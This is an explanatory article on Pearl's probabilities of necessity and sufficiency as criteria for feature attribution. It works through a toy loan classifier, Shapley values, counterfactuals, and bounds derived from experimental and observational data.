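# Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency as criteria for feature attribution

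## Background: predictions, features and counterfactuals

A feature attribution assigns each input of a predictive model a number for how much that input contributed to a particular prediction. One family of attributions defines contribution using two ideas from the theory of causation, necessity and sufficiency. An input's value is necessary if the prediction would have changed without it, and sufficient if it would have produced the prediction in a case where both the value and the prediction were absent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized both ideas as probabilities in *Probabilities of causation* (1999). Since 2021, researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, which aims to make the outputs of opaque models understandable, have used these probabilities and closely related ones to explain classifiers.

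### A classifier that anyone can query

A classifier is a function that sorts cases into classes. Developers usually train it on past examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and the trained function is often too complicated to read. Its features are the pieces of information it takes as input, such as an applicant's income or age. If f is the classifier and x is a case, f(x) is the prediction for x.

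*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that an investigator can query f by submitting an x and reading f(x). It also restricts the prediction to 0 or 1. This loses some information when the model produces a score, but people tend to ask about thresholds anyway. In the paper's example, a loan applicant probably wonders less about her exact credit score than about why it is below 700.

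Take a lender whose classifier uses three features, each either 0 or 1. A is 1 if the applicant's income is high, B is 1 if she has savings, and C is 1 if she has a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if she does not. The classifier approves a loan when income is high and there are savings or a guarantor:

f = A and (B or C)

The rule approves three of the eight possible applications: high income with savings, high income with a guarantor, and high income with both. An applicant with all three features (A = B = C = 1) therefore gets the loan. Each feature's contrast value is 0, the only alternative to her actual value. All three features count in her favour, but in different ways, which an attribution has to express as numbers. She cannot get the loan without a high income, but savings and a guarantor can replace each other, so she could lose either one, though not both, and still get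 it.

### The Shapley value

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes the result of an attribution method as a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the credit or blame for f(x). Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. The survey cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace many of these disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

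A leading approach uses the Shapley value, a construct from cooperative game theory that divides a joint cost among players, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes. Here the players are features. Let them join one at a time, in some order, and note how far the expected prediction moves when feature j joins. The Shapley value of j is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

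φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain j. Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each set with one other feature has weight 1/6, and the set with both others has weight 1/3. The Shapley values of all features sum to the difference between f(x) and the expected prediction when no feature keeps its value. Shapley values are appealing partly because of a theorem that no other way of dividing the prediction has this property together with a few others, such as giving equal shares to features that contribute equally.

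The formula depends on the value function v(S), the expected prediction when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest do not. A classifier cannot run on a form with blanks, so something has to fill them:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, R) ]

E stands for an average, xₛ for the actual values of the features in S, and R for replacement values for the other features, drawn from a reference distribution that the investigator chooses. That distribution can be a single fixed case (such as an applicant with nothing), all past applicants, or only those past applicants who share the values in S. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the widely used SHAP method in 2017, proposed drawing from cases that share the values in S. They then approximated this by drawing from all cases, on the simplifying assumption that the features are independent, as *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) recounts. *Algorithms to estimate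 Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) raises the possibility that no neutral case exists to serve as the reference, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that tabular data, the kind a lender holds, rarely contain one.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

A Shapley value averages what f returns for various inputs. It does not by itself establish whether a change in the world would have altered the prediction. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions can be read causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

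The standard tool for causal questions is a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise, which is anything outside the model that affects it. In an example from Pearl, the season influences whether rain falls and whether a sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. A leaking water pipe would count as noise in the equation for wetness.

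An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside. In the model, this replaces X's equation with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Randomised drug trials aim to intervene in this sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Something like a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so a patient's education or health insurance no longer influences whether they take it.

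Intervening on a variable can give different probabilities from observing it. In a simplified version of the pavement example, only the season is uncertain, and the four seasons are equally likely. In spring and summer the sprinkler is on and no rain falls; in autumn and winter the sprinkler is off and it rains. A passer-by who sees that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is autumn or winter and therefore raining, so the probability that the pavement is slippery is 1. A gardener who switches the sprinkler off whatever the season learns nothing about the weather. Under do(off), the pavement is slippery only in the two rainy seasons, so the probability is 1/2.

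Now suppose that the sprinkler is on and the pavement is slippery, and someone asks whether it would have been slippery had the sprinkler been off. This is a counterfactual, and Pearl computes it in three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened (Pearl's word is abduction). The noise here is just the season, and a running sprinkler means spring or summer, hence no rain.
2. Intervene. Replace the sprinkler's equation with the constant "off".
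3. Recompute the outcome from the inferred noise and the altered equations. With no rain and no sprinkler the pavement is dry.

The probability is 0. For the same pavement and sprinkler setting, the probability is therefore 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on whether one observes, intervenes, or imagines a change to a case that has already happened. An applicant who asks about her own loan is asking for the third kind of probability. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, illustrate the difference with repayment periods. The do-operator can express the probability of approval if all applicants chose 24 months, but not the counterfactual probability that applicants whom the lender refused would have got their loans with 24 months.

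Counterfactuals require more knowledge. Pearl notes that a causal diagram and the observed frequencies are generally not enough to determine them; one also needs the form of the equations. A classifier supplies one equation, since f determines the prediction and the investigator can query it. The equations that relate the features to one another describe the world outside the classifier. If a high income helps people save, then an intervention on someone's income may also change her savings, whereas editing the income entry on her form leaves the savings entry unchanged.

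### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In logic, x is a sufficient condition for y if x implies y, and a necessary condition for y if y implies x. So x is sufficient for y exactly when y is necessary for x. For example, if being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

As Watson and colleagues point out, if x is a necessary cause of y, it does not follow that y is a sufficient cause of x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked door that can be opened without force only by using the key. In logic, this makes opening the door without force sufficient for having used the key. Anyone who sees the door opened this way can infer that somebody used the key, but opening the door does not cause anyone to use it. The entry distinguishes a reason for thinking that something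 happened from a reason why it happened, and reversing the condition gives only the first. A causal account therefore has to treat x as the cause in both definitions. Necessity concerns what happens when x is removed from a case where x and y both occurred, and sufficiency concerns what happens when x is added to a case where neither occurred.

Pearl argues that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency. A fire would not have broken out without oxygen, but oxygen is an awkward explanation because it is also present when nothing burns. If necessity were the only criterion, we would have to accept it anyway. Sufficiency alone is also inadequate, because it would rule out a marksman's shot from a kilometre away as the explanation of a death. Such a shot is very unlikely to kill, but when it does, the victim would have lived without it.

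Using probabilities instead of certainties creates a separate difficulty. In logic, "x implies y" is equivalent to "not y implies not x", but as Watson and colleagues point out, the corresponding conditional probabilities can differ. Suppose that 90 of 100 borrowers own a car, and that 81 of those 90 repay, as do 9 of the 10 without a car. The probability of repayment given a car is 0.9. Of the 10 borrowers who default, only one has no car, so the probability of no car given default is 0.1. Anyone who wants to define degrees of necessity and sufficiency must therefore choose between formulas whose logical counterparts are equivalent, and researchers have made different choices.

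### A short history

Pearl traces the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred to David Hume in 1748 and John Stuart Mill in 1843, and the distinction between necessary and sufficient causes to Mill. In the 1960s, I. J. Good tried to capture this distinction with conditional probabilities and J. L. Mackie with logical implications. Mackie proposed that a cause is at least a needed part of some larger condition that suffices for the effect, though other conditions would also suffice. Savings in the loan classifier fit this description because they secure the loan only in combination with a high income, and a guarantor could take their place. Pearl objected that the notation in both approaches could not distinguish stable mechanisms from passing logical or statistical relationships.

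Pearl published his own definitions, which used structural causal models to make that separation, in *Synthese* in 1999. He had in mind courts, where a plaintiff must show that the defendant's action more probably than not caused the damage, and epidemiologists, who want to know whether an exposure caused a particular case of disease. He also mentioned computer systems that generate verbal explanations. Data often don't determine the probabilities he defined exactly, so Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, derived the narrowest ranges that the data allow, under weaker assumptions than Pearl had made in 1999. They also showed that experiments and observational records together can yield information that neither provides alone.

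Two groups applied these ideas to machine-learning models in March 2021. Galhotra and colleagues built LEWIS, named after the philosopher David Lewis, which uses a causal diagram to score single attributes by Pearl's probabilities. Watson and colleagues built LENS, which searches for small sets of features that suffice for a prediction and allows logical and purely probabilistic readings as well as causal ones. They quote the LEWIS paper as calling non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading", but disagree, arguing that many common uses of the words are not causal.

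Pearl defined the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for events that either happen or do not. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, treat causes and outcomes with any finite number of values, and offer a proof that a single formula gives the tightest possible bounds for all of them.

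## The three probabilities defined for a model's input

Pearl's probabilities compare an outcome under two settings of the same variable. For a classifier, the variable is an input feature and the outcome is a prediction. Let x mean that the feature has the value of interest (for the loan classifier, a 1) and x′ that it has its contrast value (a 0). Let y mean that the lender approves the loan and y′ that it refuses. Y(x) stands for the decision that would result from setting the feature to x, whatever value it actually has, and Y(x′) for the decision that would result from setting it to x′. In this notation, Pearl's definitions are:

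- Probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(x′) = y′ | x, y )
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(x) = y | x′, y′ )
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P( Y(x) = y and Y(x′) = y′ )

The vertical bar means "given". The PN of a high income is the share of approved high-income applicants whom the lender would have refused had their income been low. The PS of a high income is the share of refused low-income applicants whom the lender would have approved had their income been high. PNS has no condition, so it is the share of all applicants who would get the loan with a high income but not with a low one.

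PS excludes everyone who already has the loan because Pearl understands sufficiency as the capacity to produce an outcome, and an outcome can only be produced where it is absent. Watson and colleagues use similar names in LENS for quantities with different definitions. LENS sufficiency is P(outcome given factor), and LENS necessity is P(factor given outcome).

### The scores of the loan classifier

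Suppose each of the three features is set by an independent fair coin flip, so all eight possible applications are equally likely. The lender approves three of them, all with a high income.

If those three applicants had a low income instead, the lender would refuse them all, so the PN of income is 1. The lender refuses all four applicants with a low income. If their income were high, it would approve three of them, but not the one with neither savings nor a guarantor, so the PS of income is 3/4. The decision depends on income whenever the applicant has savings or a guarantor, which is true for three of the four combinations of those two features, so the PNS is also 3/4.

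Two of the approved applicants have savings. One also has a guarantor and would keep the loan without savings, while the other would lose it, so the PN of savings is 1/2. Three refused applicants lack savings. Adding savings would help only the one with a high income and no guarantor, since the other two have a low income, so PS is 1/3. The decision depends on savings only when income is high and there is no guarantor, which is one of the four combinations of income and guarantor, so PNS is 1/4. A guarantor has the same role in the rule as savings, so it gets the same scores.

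| Feature | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Pearl proved that, under exogeneity, PN equals PNS divided by P(y | x), and PS equals PNS divided by P(y′ | x′). Exogeneity holds here because the coins are independent, so these formulas can be used to check the scores. The lender approves half of the applicants with savings, so PN is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2. It refuses three quarters of those without savings, so PS is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. Since dividing by a probability never makes a number smaller, PNS cannot exceed PN or PS under exogeneity.

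### How the three are linked

PNS is not the product of the other two, which for savings would be 1/6. For a feature with only two values, the relationship is

PNS = P(x, y)·PN + P(x′, y′)·PS

Tian and Pearl's proof relies on consistency, the rule that setting a feature to the value it already has changes nothing. For savings, PNS is the share of people who would get the loan with savings but not without them. Some of these people have savings. By consistency, they also have the loan, so they belong to the group (x, y). They are exactly the members of that group who would lose the loan without savings, so their share of the population is P(x, y)·PN. The rest have no savings and, by consistency, no loan, so they belong to the group (x′, y′). They are exactly the members of that group who would gain the loan with savings, so their share is P(x′, y′)·PS. Everyone either has savings or does not,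 so the two shares add up to PNS.

For savings, two applications in eight belong to the first group and three in eight to the second:

2/8 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4

Each 1/8 corresponds to a single application. One has a high income, savings and no guarantor, and the other is the same application without the savings.

The two weights in this sum, 2/8 and 3/8, add up to 5/8 instead of 1, so PNS is not an average of PN and PS. The remaining three applications have savings but no loan, or a loan but no savings. They contribute nothing to the sum. For example, savings were not enough for an applicant who had them and did not get a loan.

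When the input can take more than two values, the equation becomes an inequality. Suppose applicants choose a repayment period of 12, 24 or 36 months, and that x is 24 months and x′ is 12. Someone who chose 36 months might get the loan with 24 months but not with 12. She would then count toward PNS, but she belongs to neither of the groups in the formula. Galhotra and colleagues therefore add 1 − P(x) − P(x′), the share of people with some other value, and show that PNS is at most the resulting sum.

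### What each one measures

According to Tian and Pearl, PS measures whether an active process can produce the outcome, while the emphasis in PN is on the absence of other processes that could account for it. Pearl illustrates the difference with a firing squad. A court orders an execution with probability 1/2. If it does, a captain gives the signal and two riflemen, both perfect shots, fire at the prisoner. Given that the first rifleman fired and the prisoner died, the prisoner would have died anyway from the other rifleman's shot, so the PN of the first shot is 0. Given that nobody fired and the prisoner is alive, a shot from the first rifleman would have killed him, so its PS is 1. PNS is 1/2, because the first shot determines whether the prisoner lives only if the court does not order the execution. PNS can exceed PN here because the shot is not exogenous, since the court's order determines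 whether both riflemen fire.

Pearl proved that an independent obstacle to an outcome leaves PN unchanged, and that an independent alternative cause leaves PS unchanged. Two changes to the loan example illustrate these results. Suppose first that the lender vetoes a random tenth of the loans that the classifier approves. The PN of income is still 1 and that of savings still 1/2, because everyone with a loan must have escaped the veto. The PS of income falls from 0.75 to 0.675, because a tenth of the applicants who would have qualified with a high income would have been vetoed. Now suppose that there is no veto, but the lender grants loans to a random tenth of all applicants regardless of what their forms contain. The PS of income stays at 0.75, because anyone without a loan cannot have been in that tenth. Its PN falls from 1 to about 0.87, because some of the approved applicants would have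 got a loan even with a low income.

PN is therefore the relevant measure when a decision has been made and someone wants to know what was responsible for it. It gets most attention in court, where both the defendant's action and the damage are usually well established. PS is relevant when someone wants to bring about a decision or know what would bring it about. Tian and Pearl give the example of a policy maker who wonders how dangerous an exposure would be to people who are still healthy. Galhotra and colleagues apply the same distinction to lending. For an approved applicant in their example, credit history has a necessity score of 53%, the probability that he would have been refused the loan if his history had been worse. For a refused applicant, the purpose of the loan has a sufficiency score of 28%, the probability that she would have been approved if she had wanted the money for furniture.

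A refused applicant may also want to know what was responsible for the refusal. If refusal is the outcome and low income is the feature value, the PN of low income is the probability that she would have got the loan with a high income, given that she has a low income and no loan. The PS of high income for approval is defined as the same probability, which is 3/4 in the loan example. PNS also stays the same when the outcome and the feature value are both reversed.

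In medicine, PNS is the probability that a patient would recover with a treatment but not without it. Mueller and Pearl call this the probability of benefit. The probability of harm is the probability that the patient would recover without the treatment but not with it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) recounts their argument that a decision to treat should consider both probabilities, not just the average effect, which is benefit minus harm.

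The average effect can be zero even when a cause is often necessary and sufficient for the outcome. In one of Pearl's examples, someone bets on a fair coin and wins a dollar for a correct guess. Betting heads instead of tails would turn a loss into a win half of the time and a win into a loss the other half, so the average effect is zero but PNS is 1/2. If the person bets heads and wins, PN is 1, because the coin must have landed heads and a bet on tails would have lost. In the loan classifier, gaining a favourable feature never causes anyone to lose a loan, so the probability of harm is zero and PNS equals the average effect.

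### From a population to one applicant

The scores in the table describe a population. An applicant with all three features can get a more definite answer, because anyone with access to the classifier can edit her form and submit it again:

| Change to her form | Decision |
|---|---|
| Income to low | Refused |
| Savings removed | Approved |
| Guarantor removed | Approved |
| Savings and guarantor both removed | Refused |

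The PN of 1/2 for savings is an average over two applicants. The value is 0 for the applicant with both savings and a guarantor and 1 for the applicant with savings but no guarantor, so 1/2 would be a poor explanation to give either of them.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, discuss a "but-for" test that covers sets of features as well as single ones. A set passes if changing all its members would change the outcome and changing only some of them would not. The two sets that pass for this applicant are income alone and savings together with the guarantor. The test does not determine how much responsibility savings and the guarantor each have. One could assign responsibility only to the pair as a whole or split it equally between the two, but Urbaniak and colleagues find neither option satisfying in general.

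Pearl's probabilities can be read in two ways. The population reading uses only the conditions in the definition, and the individual reading adds the person's other known features. Pearl's framework directly allows the individual reading for the probability of necessity (PN), because we can condition on any further evidence about the case along with x and y.

The difference between the two readings can be large. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that checks the credit of 90% of male applicants but only 20% of female applicants, and refuses everyone it does not check. The bank has refused Bob, who has bad credit. Among all refused applicants with bad credit, the probability that good credit would have led to approval is 0.53, because the group includes many women whom the bank would have refused without checking their credit. For Bob, whom the bank was likely to check, the probability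 is 0.90.

In medicine, even experiments on narrowly defined groups cannot test the same person both with and without a treatment, as Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) point out in *Causes of Effects*. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) concludes that population data can nevertheless bound an individual's response, sometimes narrowly. When the question concerns only the classifier f, the investigator can observe both outcomes by submitting the same form twice with one entry changed.

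Sufficiency is harder to interpret for an individual, because an approved applicant already has both the feature value and the loan. Pearl accepts the odd consequence that nothing can be a sufficient cause, in his sense, of an event in a world where that event has already happened. Testing whether high income could produce the approved applicant's loan requires imagining her without either and then adding the income.

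It is not always clear which facts about the real case to carry over into the imagined one. Pearl describes a rifleman whose shots hit their target 99% of the time. A prisoner dies, and an examiner finds the bullet in his leg and concludes that he died of fear. The shot was evidently not sufficient to kill, but adding the finding to the condition of PS would describe a living prisoner who already has a bullet in his leg before the rifleman fires. Pearl instead conditions on what the examiner would find if the rifleman fired. The problem does not arise when someone edits a single entry on a loan form, but it does when changing one feature would change another.

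### When a score has no value

A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability of the condition. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which applies the three probabilities to time series, therefore defines PN and PS only where the conditioning event has nonzero probability.

For the applicant with all three features, the individual reading of PS for savings holds her income and guarantor fixed. The condition requires an applicant with a high income, a guarantor and no savings whom the lender refused. The classifier approves everyone with a high income and a guarantor, so no such applicant exists and PS is undefined. For her income, the condition requires a refused applicant with a low income, savings and a guarantor. Such an applicant exists and would get the loan with a high income, so PS is 1.

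Urbaniak and colleagues face the same difficulty with Bob's sex. To find out whether being male was sufficient for his refusal, they would need a woman with bad credit whom the bank had approved, but under its rules the bank approves no women with bad credit.

PS or PN can also be undefined for a whole population. If a lender approves everyone, PS is undefined for every feature because there are no refused applicants. If it refuses everyone, PN is undefined. PNS is not conditional, so it always has a value, which would be 0 in both cases. A PS of 0 means that some refused applicants lack the feature and that adding it would help none of them, whereas an undefined PS means that there are no such applicants. A method that reports 0 in both situations hides this difference.

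### Where intermediate scores come from

Suppose f is deterministic, so the same form always leads to the same decision. Suppose also that the investigator knows all the applicant's entries, has fixed the contrast value, and assumes that changing one feature would not change the others. Then testing whether her savings were necessary takes only two runs of the classifier, one with savings and one without. The decision either changes or it does not, so her PN is 0 or 1. Her PS, where it has a value, is 0 or 1 for the same reason.

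This agrees with Pearl's general framework, in which chance arises only from not knowing the prior conditions. Tian and Pearl note that once those conditions are known, a counterfactual in a deterministic model has probability zero or one. A score of 0.4 must therefore be an average over something the investigator has not specified, rather than a measure of how strongly a single known form depends on a single known change.

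The most familiar source of intermediate scores is averaging over people, which produces the 1/2 for savings in the population. If a feature has more than two values, averaging over the contrast values can also produce them. Suppose the lender records income in four bands and treats the top two as high. If an applicant has savings and her income is in the top band, moving it down one band changes nothing, but she loses the loan if it moves down two or three. The PN of her income band is 0 or 1 for each comparison, but averages 2/3 if the investigator weights the three alternatives equally.

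An investigator can also let some of the other features vary. If the investigator removes the savings of the applicant who has all three features and redraws her guarantor entry by tossing a coin, the lender refuses her with probability 1/2, although it would always approve her with her real guarantor. This 1/2 is an average over two versions of her application, one with her guarantor and one without, and doesn't measure uncertainty about her actual application.

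Noise can produce a graded score even for one person and one contrast value. Bob's score is 0.90, for example, because he may have been one of the men whose credit the bank did not check, in which case good credit would not have helped him. Noise can also affect how the features respond to one another. If three in ten guarantors would withdraw when an applicant lost her savings, then losing her savings would make the applicant with all three features lose her loan with probability 0.3. Editing only the savings entry on her form would still give a probability of 0.

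### Three choices behind every score

These definitions don't specify what counts as the event, what to contrast it with, or whom to average over, so anyone who computes the probabilities has to decide.

In the loan example, the event is a single entry on a form. Other methods use larger or less obvious units. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) lists sets of features, pieces of text, parts of a graph and masks among the units used in earlier work, and uses continuous regions of inputs and outputs itself. The choice of unit can change the score. For the applicant with all three features, savings and a guarantor each have a PN of 0 individually but a PN of 1 as a pair. The outcome must also be defined. In *Beyond Sufficiency*, a mask selects stretches of a time series, and the outcome is that the model's prediction stays the same as for the original series.

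A feature with two values has only one possible contrast, but income has several bands. For the applicant in the highest band, the PN of her income is 0 when compared with the next band, 1 when compared with the lowest band, and 2/3 when compared with an average of all the alternatives. Each number is correct for its own comparison, so a PN for her income means little unless the contrast is stated.

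Galhotra and colleagues add a context to each of the three definitions, such as applicants of a certain age, so that each probability can be averaged over everyone, a group, or a single applicant. Even for the whole population, a small change in the condition can change the result. Pearl defines two variants that condition on the outcome alone. The probability of disablement is the share of all approved applicants who would lose the loan without the feature, and the probability of enablement is the share of all refused applicants who would gain it with the feature. For savings, disablement is 1/3 where PN is 1/2, because one of the three approved applicants has no savings to lose. Enablement is 1/5 where PS is 1/3, because two of the five refused applicants already have savings. A lender who wants to know what share of its refusals a savings scheme could reverse needs the probability of enablement,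 while PS is the relevant figure for an applicant who knows only that she has no savings and no loan.

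## When the probabilities can be computed and when only bounded

Every score for the loan classifier came from applying the lender's rule to the same application twice, with and without the feature. This requires knowing the rule or being able to query it. Pearl's definitions come from a field where neither is usually possible, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. An outsider who has only a lender's records faces the same difficulty.

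### What an experiment leaves open

Suppose a lender keeps its rule secret but agrees to an experiment. It gives savings to a random half of a very large group of applicants, makes sure the other half have none, and then decides on all the applications. It approves 50% of the applicants with savings and 25% of those without. In intervention notation, P(y | do(x)) = 1/2 and P(y | do(x′)) = 1/4.

These two rates do not determine PN, however large the group. PN depends on whether the lender would also have approved, without savings, the people it approved with savings, but the experiment shows each person under only one condition. For the same reason, experiments cannot determine PNS without added assumptions, as *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes.

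Two different rules would produce exactly these results if income and guarantors are still independent coin flips:

f = A and (B or C)

g = (A and B) or (not A, not B, and C)

Rule f is the familiar one. Rule g approves applicants who have a high income and savings, and also those who have a low income, a guarantor and no savings. The second part could be a hardship scheme that excludes anyone with savings. The table lists the effect of savings on each kind of applicant, and each row covers a quarter of all applicants.

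| Income | Guarantor | Effect of savings under f | Effect of savings under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | None (approved anyway) | Help |
| High | No | Help | Help |
| Low | Yes | None (refused anyway) | Harm |
| Low | No | None (refused anyway) | None (refused anyway) |

Under both rules, half of the applicants would get the loan with savings and a quarter would get it without. But the share who would get it only with savings is a quarter under f and half under g, so PNS is 1/4 for f and 1/2 for g.

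### Bounds from two approval rates

Although the experiment does not fix PNS, it does limit it. Every applicant belongs to one of four groups: those whom the lender would approve either way, those whom savings help, those whom savings harm, and those whom it would refuse either way. PNS is the share whom savings help. The approval rate with savings is the share approved either way plus the share helped, and the approval rate without savings is the share approved either way plus the share harmed. Subtracting one from the other gives

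PNS = P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′)) + share harmed

The share harmed cannot be negative, so PNS is at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The people whom savings help would all be approved with savings and refused without them, so PNS cannot exceed either of those rates, which are 1/2 and 3/4. In general:

max[ 0, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′)) ] ≤ PNS ≤ min[ P(y | do(x)), P(y′ | do(x′)) ]

Tian and Pearl derived these bounds by linear programming. They treated the sizes of the possible groups as unknowns and the data as equations, then found the largest and smallest values of PNS that satisfied all the equations. These bounds are sharp, which means that no narrower range is justified without further data or assumptions. The loan example shows why, since the rule f has the smallest possible PNS, g has the largest, and mixtures of the two give every value in between. For example, a lender that used f for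 a random half of applicants and g for the rest would have a PNS of 3/8.

The experiment alone does not give bounds on PN or PS, because both are conditional on who has savings and a loan outside the experiment, whereas the experiment assigns savings. Under exogeneity, the approval rate among people who happen to have savings equals the rate among people who received them in the experiment. Dividing the bounds on PNS by P(y | x) then gives bounds on PN, and dividing them by P(y′ | x′) gives bounds on PS.

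| Score for savings | Lower bound | Upper bound | Value under f | Value under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| PN | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| PS | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Tian and Pearl point out that exogeneity in this sense can be tested by comparing the rates in the experiment with those in the records. A stronger version, in which having savings is independent of the two decisions jointly, can't be tested, but assuming it leaves the bounds unchanged. When exogeneity holds, the records add no information beyond the experiment. Shu and Li explain that observational data help only if people's choices depend on how they would respond.

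### Monotonicity and the excess risk ratio

Monotonicity says that savings never cost anyone a loan. The share harmed is then zero, PNS equals its lower bound, and with exogeneity all three probabilities have exact formulas:

- PNS = P(y | x) − P(y | x′)
- PN = [ P(y | x) − P(y | x′) ] / P(y | x) = 1 − 1/RR
- PS = [ P(y | x) − P(y | x′) ] / P(y′ | x′)

RR is the relative risk, P(y | x) divided by P(y | x′). It is 2 for savings, so PN is 1/2. Epidemiologists call the formula for PN the excess risk ratio or, often, the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl consider the second name a mistake because the ratio only compares frequencies. It measures attribution when exogeneity and monotonicity both hold, and the people who use it rarely state either assumption. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed the formula for PS as a measure of "causal power", the effect a cause would have if all other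 causes were suppressed.

Without monotonicity, the excess risk ratio is only a lower bound on PN. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible, on the grounds that the harm is then more likely than not due to the defendant's action. Tian and Pearl call this conservative, since PN must exceed 1/2 when the relative risk exceeds 2, but can also exceed 1/2 when the relative risk is 2 or less. Under the rule g, for example, the relative risk is exactly 2, so savings would fail the courts' test, yet every approved applicant with savings would have been refused without them.

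Monotonicity is hard to establish from data. For one problem, *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists six quantities that an investigator might want to know, and real trials could measure all of them except the probability of harm. Monotonicity assumes that this probability is zero, so the justification has to come from knowledge of the subject. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, which implies that the overall approval rate lies between P(y | do(x′)) and P(y | do(x)). But under exogeneity the overall rate is an average of those two, so a feature that helps on average always passes this test. Savings pass under g, with an overall rate of 3/8, even though they harm a quarter of the applicants.

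*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) considers a different assumption, that a person's two potential outcomes are independent given certain background facts about the person. Neither assumption implies the other. The resulting PNS depends heavily on which background facts are used. With none, independence would give savings a PNS of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is wrong for both f and g, but with income as the background fact it gives the right answer for both.

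Knowing income is enough to compute PNS exactly here, without assuming independence. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) gives a method that divides the data by a background variable, computes the bounds within each group, and combines them. Under f, the lender approves all high-income applicants with savings and half of those without, so both bounds on PNS in that group are 1/2. It approves no low-income applicants, so both bounds there are 0, and the average over the two groups is 1/4. The same calculation under g gives 1/2. Dividing applicants by whether they have a guarantor would not help, since the combined bounds would still be 1/4 and 1/2.

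Income works because, within each income group, the decision is certain in at least one of the two conditions. If everyone in a group would get the loan with savings, then savings help exactly those who would not get it without them, and an experiment can count those people. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies this to the steps a language model writes out before it answers. If the correct chain of steps always leads to the right answer, then even without assuming monotonicity, the PNS of a step is the probability of a wrong answer after that step is replaced with an incorrect one.

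### When the feature is not exogenous

People with high incomes are more likely to save. Suppose that three quarters of high-income applicants have savings and only one quarter of low-income applicants do, that each applicant still has a guarantor with probability 1/2, independent of income and savings, and that the lender uses f. In the records, the lender approves 3/4 of applicants with savings and 1/8 of those without, so the relative risk is 6 and the excess risk ratio is 5/6. But the true PN of savings is still 1/2, because half of the approved applicants with savings also have a guarantor. The excess risk ratio is higher than PN because applicants with savings are also more likely to have high incomes, which raises their approval rate.

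If the investigator has experimental results as well as records, and monotonicity holds, Tian and Pearl's formula corrects the error:

PN = [ P(y) − P(y | do(x′)) ] / P(x, y)

Under monotonicity, the numerator is the share of all applicants who would lose their loans if nobody had savings. These people all have savings now, so dividing by the share of applicants who have both savings and a loan gives PN. In the example, the lender approves 7/16 of applicants and would approve 4/16 if nobody had savings, so the numerator is 3/16. Applicants with both savings and a loan make up 6/16 of the total, so PN is 3/6, or 1/2.

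Without monotonicity, the same expression is a lower bound, but it can still determine PN exactly. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who took a painkiller by choice. In a randomized experiment, 1.6% of patients given the drug died, compared with 1.4% of those not given it. The excess risk ratio is only 0.125, which favours the manufacturer. In records of patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug. Those who took it and died made up 0.1% of all patients, and those who avoided it and died made up 1.4%. The experiment implies that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug, and the patients who avoided it already account for all of those deaths. Everyone who chose the drug and died would therefore have lived without it, so PN is 1 even without monotonicity. Neither the experiment nor the records show this alone. The records even suggest that the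 drug protects people, because terminally ill patients avoided it.

The same data determine PS much less precisely. Tian and Pearl consider a Mr. B, who is alive and has not taken the drug. The probability that he would die from taking it is between 0.2% and 3.1%, and the upper figure is almost twice the death rate in the experiment. If the drug never prevents a death, the probability is exactly 0.2%.

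### What querying the model settles

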